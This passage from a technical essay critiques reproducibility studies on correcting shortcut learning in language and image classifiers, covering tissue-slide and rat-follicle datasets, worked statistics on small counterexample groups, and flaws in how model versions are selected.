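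The correction uses two linear classifiers to find one direction in the activations for the label and another for the shortcut. A penalty during training discourages the activations from varying together along the two directions. The table shows accuracy without and with the penalty, first on test data where the shortcut is always right and then on data where it is absent or uninformative. Singh reports accuracy on the second kind of data and the gap between the two accuracies, which together give accuracy on the first.

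| | Shortcut-aligned | Shortcut-free |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 99.8 → 99.9 | 69.6 → 79.6 |
| Capitals, Gemma | 98.6 → 98.5 | 61.2 → 71.2 |
| Speaker number, Llama | 100.0 → 100.0 | 86.0 → 85.8 |
| Speaker number, Gemma | 99.7 → 99.6 | 88.2 → 88.0 |
| Word overlap, Llama | 95.2 → 95.0 | 80.2 → 90.2 |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 94.3 → 93.9 | 81.3 → 91.3 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on aligned data by at most 0.4 points. For capitals, this suggests that much of the shortcut remained. In separate runs without any added capitals, Llama scored 93.2% on ordinary sentences and Gemma 91.8%, roughly what the core features can support. The corrected models scored well above that on aligned sentences, at 99.9% and 98.5%, so they must still have used the capitals. On shortcut-free sentences, they scored 13.6 and 20.6 points below those references. The penalty barely targeted the speaker number,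 because that feature's direction was already almost at right angles to the label's.

The result for word overlap would be stronger evidence that a model can lose a shortcut with almost no loss of accuracy. If half the pairs in the balanced test set are aligned, Llama's accuracy on conflicting pairs rose from about 65% to 85%, while its accuracy on aligned pairs hardly changed. But all four gains in the table are exactly 10.0 points, which would be very unlikely for separate training runs. The main results also come from one random seed, and the plots meant to show other seeds are labeled "illustrative". These figures are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

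Singh's training set with "0%" bias contained only pairs on which overlap pointed to the wrong answer. Llama trained on this set scored 17.1 points lower on aligned pairs than on balanced ones. Singh attributes this to the balanced set being easier, but the model had probably learned the shortcut in reverse. A repetition should include a reference model trained on data in which overlap is right half the time, which would avoid this problem and show what the model can do without the shortcut.

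## Tissue slides and follicles: judging a drop with few counterexamples

Group comparisons need conflicting examples. Waterbirds and HANS have hundreds or thousands of them for testing, but a hospital or laboratory may have only a handful. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender (2026) simulated this scarcity but kept large test sets for most of their datasets, so readers can compare what an engineer would have seen with how well the networks actually worked.

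They used five datasets. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the label is whether a small square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the background's brightness. Two others use CelebA faces. In one, the label is smiling and the shortcut is a watermark's opacity; in the other, the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. The last dataset shows follicles from rat ovaries.

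Except with the follicles, each correction had 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing between versions of a network). In the symmetric variants, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images, so each of the two conflicting groups had eight training images and two validation images. The table gives percentages for the networks before any correction.

| | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy, test | Worst group, test |
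|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |
| Follicles | 89.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

On Squares, validation accuracy is 46.4 points higher than accuracy on the balanced test set. A network that used only the shortcut would score 98% on validation and 50% on the balanced test set, a difference of 48 points, so this network relied almost entirely on the shortcut. On Camelyon17, the difference is 43.7 points.

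The validation images gave little warning. The Squares network got five of the 200 wrong, and its group averages imply that these included all four conflicting images in the set. The Camelyon17 network made two errors, both in the same conflicting group. It classified both images in the other conflicting group correctly, so its average group accuracy in validation was 75%, almost 20 points too high. The training images gave no warning, because both networks had memorised them and scored 100% in every group.

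### A real gain beside a falling score

Delzer and Bender added a step to basic projection by training the layers after the projection a little further. On symmetric Squares, this raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 78.6% and worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 37.3%. They don't report accuracy on test data with the training correlation, but these two scores limit what it could be.

The four group accuracies add up to 4 × 78.6 = 314.4, and the three besides the worst add up to 277.1. The table shows the two extreme cases, assuming that the worst group is a conflicting one.

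| | Aligned groups, average | Conflicting groups | Accuracy on 98%-aligned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned groups as high as possible | 100 | 37.3 and 77.1 | 99.1 |
| Aligned groups as low as possible | 88.6 | 37.3 and 100 | 88.2 |

The uncorrected network would score about 98% on such data, so an engineer could have seen accuracy fall by up to ten points while average group accuracy rose by 27.5 points. The fall was probably small or absent here, because Delzer and Bender mapped the network's answers for every combination of square and background brightness, and the maps show no loss in the aligned groups.

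Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used to minimise the worst group's error, must have greatly reduced the Squares network's accuracy on 98%-aligned data. With this method, the network averaged 61.3% across the four groups and scored 50.3% on the worst. The accuracies of the two conflicting groups therefore add up to at least 100.6, which leaves at most 144.6 for the two aligned groups, an average of 72.3%. Accuracy on 98%-aligned data was then at most 71.9%, a fall of at least 26 points, although average group accuracy rose by ten points and worst-group accuracy by almost 49.

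Most of this fall looks like shortcut accuracy that the network failed to replace, since the original network had hardly used the small square. But its activations must already have carried the square's brightness in a usable form, because Delzer and Bender brought the same network to 94.5% by retraining only the last layer with counterfactual knowledge distillation. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, in which a generative model alters each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its old label.

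Kirichenko and colleagues' method, which also retrains only the last layer, reached just 52.1% on Squares. It used 32 real images, eight from each group, all taken from the training set. The network already classified them correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. Someone who used this result to check for core features would have wrongly concluded that the network had none. When counterexamples are few, a good result from a retrained last layer is evidence that the features exist, but a bad result is only weak evidence that they are missing, especially if the network was trained on those images.

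### Tissue slides with an unchanged average

In the asymmetric variant of Camelyon17, healthy tissue came equally from two hospitals, but 98% of the tumour images came from hospital 1. The test set had 1,700 images in each group. The next table compares several corrections of the same network, including the activation penalty (RR-ClArC) that Pahde and colleagues used on medical images.

| | Average group accuracy | Worst group |
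|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 75.4 | 42.1 |
| Activation penalty | 75.1 | 54.9 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 75.4 | 36.2 |
| Projection | 81.5 | 65.3 |
| Group DRO | 81.0 | 75.6 |
| Retrained last layer | 81.8 | 60.5 |

Under the activation penalty, the lowest group accuracy was 54.9%, so the group that started at 42.1% gained at least 12.8 points. The sum of all four accuracies fell from 301.6 to 300.4, so the other three groups together lost at least 14.0 points, an average of 4.7 each. With 1,700 images per group, the standard error of a single accuracy is about one point, so the choice of test images can't explain these changes.

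The losses could all be shortcut accuracy. In the training data, healthy images from hospital 2 outnumber tumour images 25 to 1, while about two thirds of the images from hospital 1 show a tumour. A network that stops using the hospital as a clue should do worse on healthy tissue from hospital 2 and on tumours from hospital 1, and better on the other two groups. If the 14 points were lost on the first two groups, they need not indicate damage. A loss on healthy tissue from hospital 1 would suggest damage, or a general shift towards answering "tumour". The published scores don't show which groups lost accuracy.

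The unchanged average is a reason to suspect that something went wrong. The hospital does not predict the label in the balanced test set, so a network that stops using it should improve there, and three other corrections did raise the average by about six points. The most informative of these, retraining only the last layer, reached 81.8%, so the original activations could support at least that accuracy. The network with the activation penalty scored 6.7 points lower. Its further training may have weakened the tumour features, or its last layer may use them badly, and only fitting a new last layer to its activations could show which.

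Counterfactual distillation also left average accuracy unchanged, but worst-group accuracy fell by almost six points. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause by inspecting the generated images. They note that without expert knowledge it is hard to tell whether an altered tissue image is realistic or what its true class is.

### How many follicles a verdict takes

The follicle data come from tests of whether a chemical harms the ovaries of rats' female offspring. Laboratories count primordial (resting) and growing follicles, and a classifier could save them much of this work. The number of layers of granulosa cells around the egg cell determines the class, but growing follicles are usually also larger. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists 776 small and 155 large primordial follicles, and 117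 small and 459 large growing ones. Size alone would correctly classify 82% of them. This correlation exists in nature, so new slides will probably share it, but a chemical that changed follicle size could mislead a classifier that relies on size.

Correcting the network with group DRO, projection, the activation penalty or counterfactual distillation gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.7% on follicles each time. How much this number means depends on the size of the group, which Delzer and Bender don't state. They describe a test set of 10% of the data, which would contain about 12 small growing follicles. But the uncorrected network scored 48.1%, which is impossible with 12 images and requires at least 27, with 13 correct. Other published follicle scores, such as 70.8%, fit a group of 24. The actual split must have differed from the description, and 66.7% could be 8 of 12, 16 of 24 or 18 of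 27.

The Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that are compatible with such a score. For an observed accuracy p on n images, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 2/3, the interval runs from 48% to 81% for 27 images, from 47% to 82% for 24, and from 39% to 86% for 12. The four corrected networks could therefore differ by 20 points or more in true accuracy. The lowest of four noisy scores also tends to be lower than the true accuracy of the weakest group, because chance helps to decide which group comes last.

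Even the improvement over the uncorrected network is uncertain. If both scores refer to the same 27 follicles, correct answers rose from 13 to 18. In the most favourable case, five follicles changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. By McNemar's test, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in 16.

A five-point loss in a conflicting group would be important to detect, because losing a misleading shortcut should raise accuracy there. To detect it in four out of five such tests, at the usual 5% significance level, the loss has to equal about 2.8 standard errors. If d is the share of images whose result changes in either direction, the standard error for paired results is √((d − 0.05²)/n), so the number of images needed is

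n = 2.8² × (d − 0.05²) / 0.05²

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |
| 15% | 10% | about 780 |

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 66.7% to 61.7% would take about 1,440 counterexamples per network if the two networks were tested on separate samples. Small growing follicles make up 7.8% of the collection, so finding 460 of them would take a random sample of about 5,900 follicles. In a dataset where each conflicting group makes up 1%, finding 460 images from one group would take a random sample of 46,000. Searching for counterexamples directly takes much less work, as long as the search doesn't favour easy ones.

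### Choosing a version on data that share the correlation

Most corrections have settings, such as which layer to project at, and engineers usually keep the version with the best validation accuracy. When the validation set shares the correlation, this rule favours versions that still use the shortcut. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 98% on such a set, while one that ignores it and classifies 92% of each group correctly scores 92%.

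Delzer and Bender therefore selected most corrections by average group accuracy on the validation images. Each conflicting group has only two images, so classifying one of them differently changes that average by 12.5 points, as much as 49 aligned images would. A poorly corrected network that is right on 30% of conflicting images would have a 0.8% chance of getting all four in the validation set right. For projection, the search covered 52 combinations of 13 layers, two classes and two ways of computing the direction. If all 52 networks were that poor and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting all four right would be about one in three. A good network, right on 80% of conflicting images, would get all four right only 41% of the time.

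On the follicle images, the version of projection with the best validation score reached an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set. Another version, which differed only in how it computed the direction, reached 81.1%. The 4.5-point shortfall is therefore due to the choice of direction rather than to projection itself, though sampling error may explain part of it because there were so few images.

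Results also vary between experiments that should agree. A 2025 paper by Bender, Delzer and colleagues seems to use the same symmetric Camelyon17 setup as the later study, and both report a score of 55.3% before correction. Retraining the last layer raised the score to 71.9% in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the later study. For the follicles, both papers report 76.6% after projection, but one reports 65.9% before correction and the other 72.5%, so the improvement is either 10.7 points or 4.1.

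Bender and colleagues proposed selecting networks by *feedback accuracy*, the share of generated counterfactuals whose class has changed according to the teacher. This requires no group labels and no real conflicting examples. They found that feedback accuracy tracked test accuracy better than validation accuracy did. However, it depends on the generator and the teacher. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher, which gave counterfactual distillation information that the other corrections lacked, even with perfect group labels.

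### When software assigns the groups

Group labels are often missing, too. Delzer and Bender tried to recover them with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of the network's decisions. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so they marked the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional plot. They got no usable labels for four of the nine dataset variants. In Camelyon17, the method picked out a black bar that appeared only on some images of healthy tissue, and in the blond hair data it often grouped faces by background colour. The black bar and the background colour may be other shortcuts that arose by chance because the team drew so few images.

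As with the overlooked rulers and drains, wrong labels can make a successful correction look harmful. In the symmetric smiling data, the method assigned 30 images to one of the conflicting groups, but only six belonged there. The other 24 were aligned. If w is the share of images that truly belong to the group, c the accuracy on them and a the accuracy on the aligned images among them, then

measured group accuracy = w·c + (1 − w)·a

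Suppose only 20% of the images in the "conflicting" group are real counterexamples (w = 0.2). A correction raises accuracy on them (c) from 5% to 75% and lowers accuracy on the rest of the group (a) from 99% to 75%. The group's measured accuracy falls from 80.2% to 75%, which looks like damage to core features even though accuracy on the real counterexamples rose by 70 points. An engineer should therefore check every image in a small group by eye, which takes little time.

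The activation penalty lowered the follicle network's average group accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8% when it used labels from the clustering, but raised it to 79.8% with true labels. The wrong labels may have distorted the artifact direction and so caused real damage, or they may only have led to the choice of a bad version. Delzer and Bender could separate these explanations in the smiling data. The version they selected with faulty labels scored 57.0%, compared with 68.7% when they used true labels. But among the 20 versions with the best validation scores, all trained with the faulty labels, another did about as well as the best one trained with true labels. The faulty direction had still allowed a good correction, but the mislabelled validation images led to the selection of a worse version.
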